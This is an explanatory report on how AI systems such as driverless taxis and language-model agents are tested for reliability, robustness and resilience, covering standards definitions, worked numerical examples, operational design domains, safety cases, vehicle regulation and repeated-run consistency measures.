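# Testing AI systems for reliability, robustness and resilience in changing conditions

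## What reliability, robustness and resilience mean

Testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually begins with accuracy, the share of cases in a test set that the system gets right. An accuracy figure describes performance under one set of conditions on one occasion. A driverless taxi that detects almost every pedestrian on a dry afternoon may miss some in heavy rain. A language model that books a flight correctly on Monday may get the same booking wrong on Tuesday, and a model that reads X-rays well may do worse after the hospital buys a new scanner. Engineers and standards bodies discuss such failures in terms of reliability, robustness and resilience.

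Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance when conditions vary. Resilience means withstanding an unexpected adverse event, degrading safely and returning to normal function. Each needs its own experiment. Engineers test reliability by repetition, robustness by changing the conditions, and resilience by deliberately breaking something and observing how the system responds.

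### The definitions and where they disagree

Much of the wording used to define these terms comes from *Trustworthiness*, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in July 2022. Engineers cite it as TS 5723, and it covers information technology in general. Its committee drew the main entries from older ISO and IEC vocabularies and sometimes kept several definitions of a word for different domains. Reliability and resilience have two entries each, and robustness has one.

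AI developers mostly encounter these definitions through the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) follows TS 5723 in defining an item as reliable if it does what is required of it "without failure", over a set period and under "given conditions". Each part of the definition is necessary. A manufacturer's claim that its vehicle is 99% reliable is meaningless unless the manufacturer also states what counts as a failure, whether the figure is per trip or per year, and which roads and weather it covers. NIST itself adds that reliability is a goal for overall correctness under the conditions of expected use, over a period that can extend to the system's entire lifetime.

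NIST again uses the TS 5723 definition for robustness, a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and gives "generalizability" as a synonym. Its explanation goes further than the definition, extending robustness to uses that nobody initially anticipated and requiring a system in an unexpected setting to behave in ways that minimise potential harm to people. Maintaining performance and minimising harm can conflict. If a driverless taxi meets a flooded street, a situation its developers never considered, and pulls over, it fails the definition because it has stranded its passenger and so hasn't maintained its level of performance. However, it has probably minimised harm, as the explanation requires.

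NIST's text is least consistent on resilience. One paragraph describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or that can maintain its functions and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". The next paragraph defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". A vehicle with a spare for every sensor may withstand a sensor failure and have nothing to recover from. A vehicle without spares may fail to withstand it but recover by stopping, restarting its software and driving on a minute later. A vehicle that parks itself safely and waits for a tow truck degrades gracefully without returning to normal function. The definition at the head of this section joins withstanding, degrading and returning into one sequence, so a tester has to examine all three.

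Safe degradation also makes resilience harder to distinguish from robustness, because the taxi at the flooded street could be an example of either. In practice, they are tested differently. Robustness tests vary conditions such as rain, darkness and unfamiliar streets, while resilience tests start with an event, such as a sensor dying or a computer crashing, so the tester can time what follows.

ISO/IEC's earlier *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), known as TR 24028, defines reliability differently, as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", a phrase from the information-security vocabulary ISO/IEC 27000. This definition specifies no time interval or conditions. It suits a language model, which does not wear out but may give different answers to the same request, while the TS 5723 definition suits machines that run for hours until something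 goes wrong. TR 24028 does not define resilience or robustness in its list of terms, although it discusses both with reliability under a single heading on ways to reduce risk. Its examples of trustworthiness characteristics include resilience but not robustness; the TS 5723 list, published two years later, includes both. Both NIST and TS 5723 also draw on ISO/IEC 22989, a standard for AI terminology. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from that standard, and TS 5723 takes from it the entry for controllability, the property that lets a person or other external agent intervene in a system's functioning.

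The confusion extends beyond these documents. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), written for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, reviewed about 50 frameworks and reports. It found no common vocabulary. Some definitions contradicted one another, and some were circular, defining one term by a second that referred back to the first. The paper's own scheme lists reliable, resilient and robust as separate needs, but to match "robust" to NIST's framework it had to use two of NIST's characteristics, "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes a NIST glossary of 511 terms, 218 of which have at least two definitions. The glossary's stated goal is to make readers aware of multiple meanings rather than to choose one.

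Ward and colleagues argue that loose terms lead to different requirements and to people working at cross-purposes. For example, if a city asked for "resilient" taxis, one supplier could deliver a fleet with duplicate sensors and another a fleet with no duplicates but a fast restart, and both could quote NIST in support.

A new edition of the framework could settle some of this, but NIST has not announced any change to the three definitions, so the 2023 wording appears to stand for now. According to a notice on the online copy of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a revision is in progress. The changes mentioned there come from the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's main web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*,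 also announces the revision, along with a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a companion profile on critical infrastructure. The menu on NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) still listed the framework under its old name when the agency last modified the page on 30 September 2026. The page's title reflects an executive order of that month, which requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

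### A simple measure for each property

NIST leaves the choice of metrics and pass marks to human judgment, and TR 24028 does not cover levels of trustworthiness, so testers have to choose the numbers themselves. The example below applies one simple measure of each property to a single vehicle, which is enough to show how the three properties differ. The figures are invented.

Reliability is the probability that a system survives to time t without failure. If T is the time of the first failure, then

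R(t) = P(T > t).

R starts at 1 and falls as t grows. Suppose a driverless taxi makes a hundred half-hour trips through a city in dry daylight, and its operator counts as a failure any collision, any breach of traffic law and any stop that needs outside help. The taxi completes 98 trips without failure, so the estimate of R for a single trip is 0.98. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, roughly one every 25 hours of driving, the chance of ten clean trips in a row is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, and the chance of a hundred is about 0.13. Because R for the same taxi varies this much with driving time, the definition has to specify a time interval. The assumption of independence also needs checking. If both failures happened at one junction with poor road markings, the risk is much lower than average for passengers whose routes avoid it and higher for those who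 cross it daily.

Robustness is performance in altered conditions divided by performance in normal ones:

robustness ratio = performance in altered conditions ÷ performance in normal conditions.

The operator now sends the taxi out for another hundred trips on the same routes in heavy rain, and it completes 84. The ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.86, where 1 would mean that rain made no difference. This ratio can mislead. A taxi that completes 60 trips in dry weather and 57 in rain has a higher ratio, 0.95, even though it completes far fewer trips in both conditions. The size of the change also depends on whether the tester counts successes, which fell by about a seventh, or failures, which rose eightfold, from 2 to 16. Reporting both success rates along with the ratio lets readers see both problems.

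Resilience takes in the whole course of an event, and its measure is the performance lost between the shock and full recovery. With P₀ for the normal level, P(t) for the actual level at time t, and t₀ and t₁ for the moments of shock and full recovery,

L = ∫ (P₀ − P(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁.

On a graph of performance against time, L is the area of the dip. Suppose the taxi is travelling at a steady 50 km/h when the operator switches off its lidar, the sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The taxi slows to 20 km/h and relies on its cameras and radar for six minutes while the lidar restarts, then resumes its normal speed. It was 30 km/h slower for a tenth of an hour, so it lost 3 km of travel. If it had parked and waited two hours for a technician, it would have lost 100 km.

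Measuring performance by speed alone is dangerous here, because a taxi that kept driving at 50 km/h after its lidar failed would show no loss until it hit something. The tester therefore has to include safety in the definition of performance, for example by counting any period in which the vehicle cannot stop within the distance it can see as a complete loss. Under that rule, a taxi that slows to a safe speed shows a much smaller loss than one that continues at 50 km/h.

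Suppose the operator sets three pass marks: at least 95 clean trips in a hundred, a rain ratio of at least 0.90, and a loss of no more than 5 km after a sensor failure. The taxi passes on reliability and resilience but fails on robustness. Each of the three other designs in the table passes exactly one test.

| Design | Clean trips, dry (of 100) | Clean trips, heavy rain (of 100) | Rain ratio | Loss after sensor failure | Passes |
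|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras that work well only in dry weather, no spares | 98 | 49 | 0.50 | 100 km | Reliability |
| Radar that rain hardly affects, no spares, software that mishandles left turns | 70 | 67 | 0.96 | 100 km | Robustness |
| Cameras with a spare for each, software that mishandles left turns | 80 | 48 | 0.60 | 3 km | Resilience |

The radar vehicle fails about as often in dry weather as in wet, because its failures come from software that handles left turns poorly in any weather. It is robust in the sense that its performance, though mediocre, stays consistent as the weather changes. NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. For example, an engineer who replaces a precise but weather-sensitive sensor with a coarser, steadier one gives up some accuracy to gain some robustness.

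Whether a test measures reliability or robustness depends on the conditions in which the manufacturer has promised the vehicle will work. These conditions, called the operational design domain, cover roads, weather, light and speeds. If the domain includes heavy rain, then rain is one of the "given conditions" and the 16 failures in the rain count as reliability failures. If the domain is limited to dry weather, the same trips test robustness, because they measure how the vehicle copes with conditions outside the domain.

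### Distribution shift and the missing specification

Rain lowers the taxi's performance because images in rain differ from most of the images it learned from. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. NIST warns in the framework's summary that training data can change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", and affect how a system functions in ways that are hard to understand.

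A shift can do damage without any new situation arising, simply through a change in the mix. If the taxi succeeds on 98% of dry trips and 84% of rainy ones, and p is the share of trips in rain, its overall success rate is

(1 − p) × 0.98 + p × 0.84.

In a test where 5% of trips are rainy, the formula gives 97.3%. In a city where 40% are rainy, it gives 92.4%. The failure rate nearly triples, from 2.7% to 7.6%, although the taxi has not changed. This is a good reason to follow two of NIST's suggestions, which are to use test sets that represent the conditions of expected use and to consider breaking results down by segment. With separate figures for dry and wet trips, the operator in the rainy city can calculate the 92.4% figure from the first city's tests.

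The calculation stops working when the taxi meets a condition that the test left out. If the taxi drives in snow but was tested only on dry and wet roads, the formula needs a figure for snow that nobody has measured. The dry and wet figures are not safe substitutes, because snow hides lane markings and changes the outlines of roadside objects.

Engineers can also build confidence in ordinary software by reading its code. A lift controller, for example, may be required to keep the doors shut while the lift is moving. A reviewer can find the lines of code that enforce this requirement, follow each path through them, and establish what the program will do in cases that nobody has tried. A reviewer can learn much less this way about a learned system. ISO/IEC TR 24028 defines training as establishing or improving a model's parameters using training data. Programmers write the training procedure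 and design the structure of the network, but the system's behaviour depends on the parameters, which may run to many millions of numbers, with no line that corresponds to a requirement such as "brake for pedestrians".

Even a reviewer who could read the parameters would have no complete specification to check them against. Nobody can define, in pixel values, what a pedestrian looks like from every angle or half hidden by a van. Developers use machine learning largely because they cannot write such a rule. They rely instead on labelled examples, which include only what somebody thought to collect. A network with no bugs can therefore still fail to detect a person carrying a ladder. TR 24028 accordingly lists difficulties in specifying an AI system separately from software defects.

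Testers cannot try every input either. A one-megapixel colour image holds three million values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. Most of those images are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody has a list of the rest. Engineers can and should still review the conventional code around the network, such as a routine that caps the vehicle's speed, but evidence about the network itself has to come mostly from its behaviour on a sample of cases. How widely that evidence applies depends on how the testers chose the sample and how closely the world continues to resemble it. NIST notes that organisations often assess systems already in use through continued testing or monitoring.

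### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Snow covering half a stop sign and a sticker designed to make the sign unreadable to a camera may cause the same error, but they need different tests. A tester can estimate how often snow falls, and snow is not aimed at the vehicle's weak points. If a particular pattern of snow defeats the camera at one sign in a million, the operator can use that rate and the number of signs the fleet passes in a year to estimate how many errors to expect. An attacker who discovers the pattern can reproduce it on every sign in the city, so the rate no longer predicts how often the camera will fail. Tests against attack have to search for the worst case an attacker could produce, and the attacker may change tactics after the developers fix the first weakness.

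Standards bodies partly observe the distinction. TR 24028 lists AI-specific security threats, such as poisoned training data and model stealing, separately from hardware faults. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, separate from the risk framework. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, and these categories don't apply to natural events such as rainstorms. A week earlier, the agency had announced a report on how organisations handle AI failures. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) separates cyberattacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering splitting its guidance the same way, because a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong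 outputs or unsafe decisions.

The framework groups "secure" with "resilient" as one characteristic, treats resilience as a part of security, and extends it to adversarial use and abuse of a model. This makes sense for an organisation that has to manage every risk at once, but for a tester it mixes failures whose frequency can be estimated with failures that an opponent chooses. From here on, robustness means keeping up performance under natural variation and accidental faults, and resilience means coping with unintended shocks during use. A tester who switches off a lidar is imitating such a shock. A vehicle that passes every test of this kind may still be easy to attack, which only security testing can reveal.

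## Specifying the conditions and the performance required

The invented taxi failed on robustness because it completed only 84 of 100 trips in heavy rain. A second tester could pass the same vehicle by counting 3 mm of rain an hour as heavy instead of the operator's 20 mm, or by accepting a rain ratio of 0.80 instead of 0.90. Nobody can compare the two results, or tell what either means for a passenger, until both testers write down their conditions and pass mark. They need to do this before the test, because a tester who has seen the results can choose a definition of heavy rain that excludes the failures.

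### The operational design domain

The written conditions for an automated vehicle make up its operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines this domain to include place, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic.

A usable domain for the taxi would cover at least road, weather, light, traffic and connectivity. It might allow streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less, rain up to a stated rate, night driving only under street lamps, traffic that includes cyclists but no trams, and districts where the mobile signal is good enough for remote staff to see the vehicle's camera images.

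Manufacturers can easily write a domain that sounds precise but isn't. The entry *operational design domain*, in an online version of the transport vocabulary ISO/TS 14812, gives the example of a feature for access-controlled freeways "in low-speed traffic, under fair weather conditions" and with optimal road maintenance. A tester can check whether a freeway has controlled access, but not whether conditions are "low-speed", "fair" or "optimal" until each term has a number or a test.

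ISO 34503 provides headings for those numbers. It specifies a hierarchy of attributes for describing operational design domains and a format for writing them down (ISO, 2023). It mainly concerns vehicles at level 3, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over, and level 4, which need no human driver within their domain. The top of the hierarchy separates scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Scenery includes zones, junctions, temporary structures and the drivable area, which is further divided into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Weather covers air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall, while airborne particles such as fog and dust have a separate branch.

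The hierarchy is most useful for avoiding omissions. An engineer who lists conditions from memory may forget roundabouts, but one who works down the junction branch has to decide whether to include them. ISO lets manufacturers set the limits, so two companies can follow the standard and still define very different domains. A list of attributes also omits any condition that its committee didn't think of.

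### Turning "heavy rain" into numbers

Weather services define "heavy" rain differently. American meteorologists use the term for rain above 7.6 mm per hour, while Britain's Met Office starts at 4 mm per hour for steady rain. Specifying a vehicle's operating domain as "up to 7.6 mm per hour" removes that ambiguity, but the limit also needs an averaging period. If 10 mm falls in ten minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the rate is 10 mm per hour averaged over the hour, but 60 mm per hour over the ten minutes when the vehicle had to drive in the rain. The place of measurement also matters, because a gauge at the airport may stay dry during a cloudburst downtown.

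How hard the driving is depends on more than the rain rate. Spray from a lorry can block a camera's view even in light rain, and a road stays slippery after the rain has stopped. Testers therefore also need the visibility and the friction coefficient, μ. Visibility is the distance in metres at which an object can still be made out. The friction coefficient is roughly the largest braking force the tyres can produce divided by the vehicle's weight, and is typically about 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.4 on wet asphalt and 0.1 on ice.

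Speed ties these quantities together. A vehicle moving at speed v, with a response time t before the brakes act, stops within

d = v·t + v² ÷ (2·μ·g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 50 km/h and with half a second to respond, the taxi needs about 19 m on dry asphalt, 32 m on wet asphalt and 105 m on ice. If it can see 60 m ahead, 50 km/h is slow enough in the wet and far too fast on ice, where the limit is about 37 km/h. A domain that permits 50 km/h, 60 m of visibility and μ of 0.1 as three separate limits is therefore unsafe when all three occur at once. The manufacturer has to let the permitted speed depend on the other two.

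EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a test site whose characteristics, including friction, correspond to the declared domain, according to guidance from the Commission's research service (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, 2025). A manufacturer that includes wet roads in that domain can't rely on braking tests from a dry track.

### Hazards with nothing broken

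The vehicle is supposed to work in the conditions the domain lists, but some of them will still cause trouble. Older automotive safety engineering dealt mainly with faults, such as a short circuit in the brake controller, but a camera dazzled by low sun has no fault. The EU regulation defines functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, separately from operational safety, which concerns hazards "without system faults" from causes such as fog, shadows or a missed detection.

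Engineers call this second subject the safety of the intended functionality, and its main standard is ISO 21448, published in 2022. The standard describes harm as the result of a chain of events. A triggering condition, such as low sun on a wet road, exposes a functional insufficiency, such as a camera that can't resolve dark objects next to a bright reflection. The software misses a pedestrian, so the taxi doesn't brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if the pedestrian is in the taxi's path and nobody can prevent the collision. The insufficiency may also be in the specification, for example if the developers never required the taxi to recognise a person carrying a ladder.

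ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: dry road at noon, which the taxi handles well | Area 2: low sun on a wet road, where engineers have seen it miss pedestrians |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an untested street layout that would cause no trouble | Area 3: an untested combination that would make it miss someone |

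Testing is meant to shrink areas 2 and 3. In area 2, engineers reproduce the triggering condition, measure how often the taxi fails, and change the camera, the software, the speed limit in glare, or the domain. They then repeat the test to find out whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In area 3, they search for undiscovered scenarios through long drives, simulation and varied combinations of conditions. Once they find a scenario, it moves to area 2, where they can work on it.

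A team that searches harder will therefore report more hazards for a while, even if its vehicle is no worse than a competitor's. The standard requires an argument that the remaining risk is low enough. It doesn't require teams to empty area 3, because nobody could verify that they had. Estimating how much is still unknown requires separate statistical methods.

### Covering combinations of conditions

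Triggering conditions often combine attributes, such as low sun and a wet road, so testers have to decide which combinations to try. Suppose the taxi's operator picks five factors (rain, light, road, traffic and connectivity) and four levels for each. That gives 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. If each one takes an hour on a test track, the full set takes 128 eight-hour days, or about half a working year.

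Pairwise testing is a common way to reduce the number of tests. The tester makes sure that every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of each other factor, rather than trying every complete combination. With five factors of four levels each, this takes at least 16 tests, because rain and light alone have 16 pairs of levels and each test can include only one of them. Sixteen tests are also enough, because the five factors form ten pairs of factors, which makes 160 pairs of levels. Each test covers ten of these, and a suitable arrangement covers all 160 exactly once.

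The grid below is one such arrangement. The three digits in a cell give the levels of road (1 residential street, 2 main road, 3 junction with signals, 4 roundabout), traffic (1 none, 2 light, 3 dense, 4 stop-and-go) and connectivity (1 full, 2 slow, 3 intermittent, 4 none).

| Rain | Daylight | Low sun | Street lamps | Unlit night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 3 |
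| 2 mm/h | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4 |
| 8 mm/h | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 1 |
| 20 mm/h | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |

Suppose the taxi fails only when heavy rain, an unlit night and a roundabout coincide. The only test with 20 mm of rain an hour on an unlit night takes place on a residential street, so the taxi passes all 16 tests despite the defect. The five factors have 640 combinations of three levels, and the 16 tests cover 160 of them. Covering all 640 takes 64 tests, and covering every combination of four levels takes 256.

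The argument for testing conditions only in pairs comes from conventional software, where many faults appear when just one or two settings have particular values. The argument is weaker for learned perception. A camera-based system may detect a pedestrian despite mild glare, some spray or dark clothing alone, but miss the pedestrian when all three occur together.

Pairwise coverage has other gaps that more factors per test won't close. One run per cell will usually miss a failure that occurs one time in ten. Tests at 8 and 20 mm of rain an hour won't reveal odd behaviour at 12 mm, and the tests don't vary factors missing from the list, such as wet leaves. Sixteen passes can't be used to estimate the failure rate on the road, because the grid gives cloudbursts and dry weather equal weight.

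Under the EU regulation, the approval authority selects the combinations of test parameters. The test cases must provide "sufficient test coverage" of scenarios, parameters and environmental influences, but the passage quoted by Ciuffo and colleagues doesn't specify a number of tests or a required strength of combination. For untested conditions inside the domain, the manufacturer must use other evidence to satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays under safe control.

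### The pass mark and the safety case

A pass mark for a whole vehicle usually involves a comparison with human drivers. The EU regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the domain. The manufacturer has to show that there is no unreasonable risk, both for the domain as a whole and for each safety-relevant scenario.

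The second requirement matters because a system can outperform human drivers on average and still do worse in some conditions. Suppose human drivers have 10 collisions per million km in dry weather and 20 in rain, while the taxi has 5 and 30. If a tenth of the driving is in rain, human drivers have 11 collisions per million km overall and the taxi has 7.5. The taxi would pass on the overall average but fail in rain, where it has 50% more collisions than human drivers.

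No single experiment can establish such a claim, so manufacturers assemble their evidence into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The main claim might be that the taxi is acceptably safe on its permitted streets in rain up to 8 mm an hour. Narrower claims support it, such as that the taxi detects pedestrians in time, detects when the rain exceeds the limit, and stops safely if a sensor fails. Test results or analysis support each of these narrower claims.

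The part of a safety case that most often needs scrutiny is the argument connecting test results to claims. If the pedestrian tests used sprinklers on a track, the manufacturer has to explain why sprinkler drops affect a camera much as natural rain does. Without that explanation, a hundred successful stops support a claim only about stopping under sprinklers, not in natural rain.

The best-known standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that a safety case must either address or justify leaving out, and it requires independent assessment. It also calls for the manufacturer to define indicators that would show, once vehicles are on the road, that part of the argument was wrong. It doesn't specify a number of test kilometres or a maximum collision rate, and a developer can apply it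 to a new kind of vehicle without waiting for a committee to develop a test.

Flexibility carries a risk, because the organisation that wants approval also writes the argument for it. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in 2006, killing 14 people, a British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that those preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed all along that it was safe. A reviewer can guard against this by asking what result would have made the manufacturer withdraw each claim, since evidence doesn't test a claim if no result would have led the manufacturer to withdraw it.

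### What the law requires

Vehicle regulators have chosen the safety case over a fixed examination. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, voted for two sets of rules on automated driving. One is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate treaty whose members include the United States.

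UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month. The treaty procedure for Regulation No. 185 is slower. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The global regulation doesn't automatically apply to manufacturers either. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each signatory is expected to start its own process for bringing all or part of the text into national law, or explain in writing why it can't. NHTSA is meanwhile collecting comments for an update of its voluntary guidance.

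The UN rules require manufacturers to validate their systems by simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic, and to show that each test environment is credible. An auditor examines the company's safety management system. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls the safety case the "organizing mechanism" for showing that the company has identified the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report safety-relevant occurrences.

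The pass mark is to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Nobody has turned this into a single number. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Draft guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept and expects each manufacturer to explain how it applies that concept.

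Two authorities could therefore judge the same evidence differently, and the working groups know that parts of the text are unfinished. A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessments that match no requirement. The guidance document is due for adoption in March 2027. A second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029, is meant to cover how to describe the operational design domain and what belongs in a safety case.

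The existing EU regulation is more specific about tests. Simulation can't be the sole basis for approval, and the authority must conduct or witness some physical tests, including of how the vehicle reacts to a simulated fault. Even so, Ciuffo and colleagues note that the manufacturer carries out most of the testing and the authority decides how much to check. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.

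Outside vehicles, the broadest European requirement is Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Systems that the act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article's robustness provisions also cover what this report calls resilience. A system should withstand errors and faults as far as possible, and its provider may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. A related article requires the instructions to name foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected performance. For a hiring tool, these might include applications in a language that was rare in its test data.

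Driverless cars fall under vehicle law instead, but under the act, the Commission must take the same requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

Harmonised standards are supposed to specify what "appropriate" means. A provider that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the standards were still in preparation that November, when the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties and gave the late standards as one reason. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A provider that can't rely on a listed standard has to choose its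 own metric and threshold and defend them.

### Passing by leaving out what is hard

A manufacturer that defines its own domain can exclude whatever its vehicle does badly. The taxi that failed in heavy rain would count as a success if the operator removed heavy rain from the domain. EU law permits this. Under the test rules that Ciuffo and colleagues reproduce, a listed scenario outside the domain "shall not be taken into consideration". The law's test for unreasonable risk also applies only within the domain, so a narrow enough domain could make a mediocre system look excellent.

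Defenders reply that the exclusion limits what the company may do as well as what it must prove. A taxi approved for dry weather has to stay off the road in rain, and each new location in the domain requires an amended approval and possibly more tests. Starting with a narrow domain and widening it as evidence accumulates is cautious engineering. Narrowing it again can be responsible after a failure, as when Waymo restricted its domain after floods.

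In the earlier example of a city where 40% of trips are rainy, the taxi fails on 7.6 of every 100 requested trips if it accepts them all. If it refuses the rainy ones, it fails on 1.2 and leaves 40 requests unserved. Its success rate on accepted trips rises from 92.4% to 98%, although its ability to drive in rain hasn't changed. A manufacturer that publishes the 98% should therefore also publish the share of requests the taxi refuses, which here is 40%. The 98% should be compared with human drivers' record on dry trips, because their average over all weather includes the rain that the taxi avoids.

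The reply also depends on the vehicle staying inside its domain, but rain can begin halfway through a trip. The EU regulation therefore requires manufacturers to explain how the system stays safe when conditions fall outside the domain, and requires authorities to check what the system does at the boundary. A taxi whose domain excludes heavy rain must still detect when it starts, which may be difficult because the operator excluded heavy rain for its effect on the sensors.

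## Repeating the same task to measure consistency

Testing the taxi once in each condition can't show whether a second run would end the same way. To find out, a tester keeps the task and conditions fixed and runs the system again. Much of the recent evidence on consistency comes from AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks such as changing an airline booking. A tester can return an agent to almost the same starting point hundreds of times a day, which nobody can do with a vehicle in traffic.

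### Why the same input gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If an agent deciding on a refund gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "deny" 0.3, it will deny about three in ten identical requests. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

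Answers can still differ at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for each token. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

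In work that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that the order changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up the sums. The answer to one user's request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors that finish their work at slightly different times. The lab published code to deal with the batching problem, but a customer who rents a model from another company cannot control how its servers do the arithmetic.

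Agents also depend on tools and surroundings that change between runs. A web search may return a new page, a booking system may time out, or somebody else may buy the last seat on a flight. Testers can remove some of this variation by restoring the same database before every run, which helps them measure how much the model itself varies. Letting the surroundings change would bring the test closer to what users experience. The provider may also change the hosted model over months, so the system needs monitoring after release.

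### Counting repeated successes

Two measures with similar names summarise repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts at a task. The other, pass^k, is the probability of success in all k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The tester calculates the measure for each task in a set and averages the results. Developers can reasonably quote pass@k when somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with a program that has to pass tests. When every attempt takes effect, as with a refund, pass^k is the relevant figure.

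Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate both measures from recorded runs. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The formula for pass^k takes every possible selection of k runs from the record and gives the share that contains only successes. With 6 successes in 8 runs, pass^4 comes to 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. A tester who simply raised the observed rate of 0.75 to the fourth power would get 32%. That shortcut gives too high a figure on average, because the observed rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low by luck, and taking a power enlarges the errors on the high side more. The estimate also requires at least k runs of each task.

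The table compares three invented agents, each with an average success rate of 90%.

| Success rates across tasks | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | over 99.99% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An airline that handles the same refund request all day would do far better with the agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks, because staff can identify those tasks and handle them themselves. The average success rate doesn't show this advantage, but it is the right figure for someone who brings the agent eight different tasks, picked at random, and tries each one once. That user has a 43% chance of eight successes with any of the three agents.

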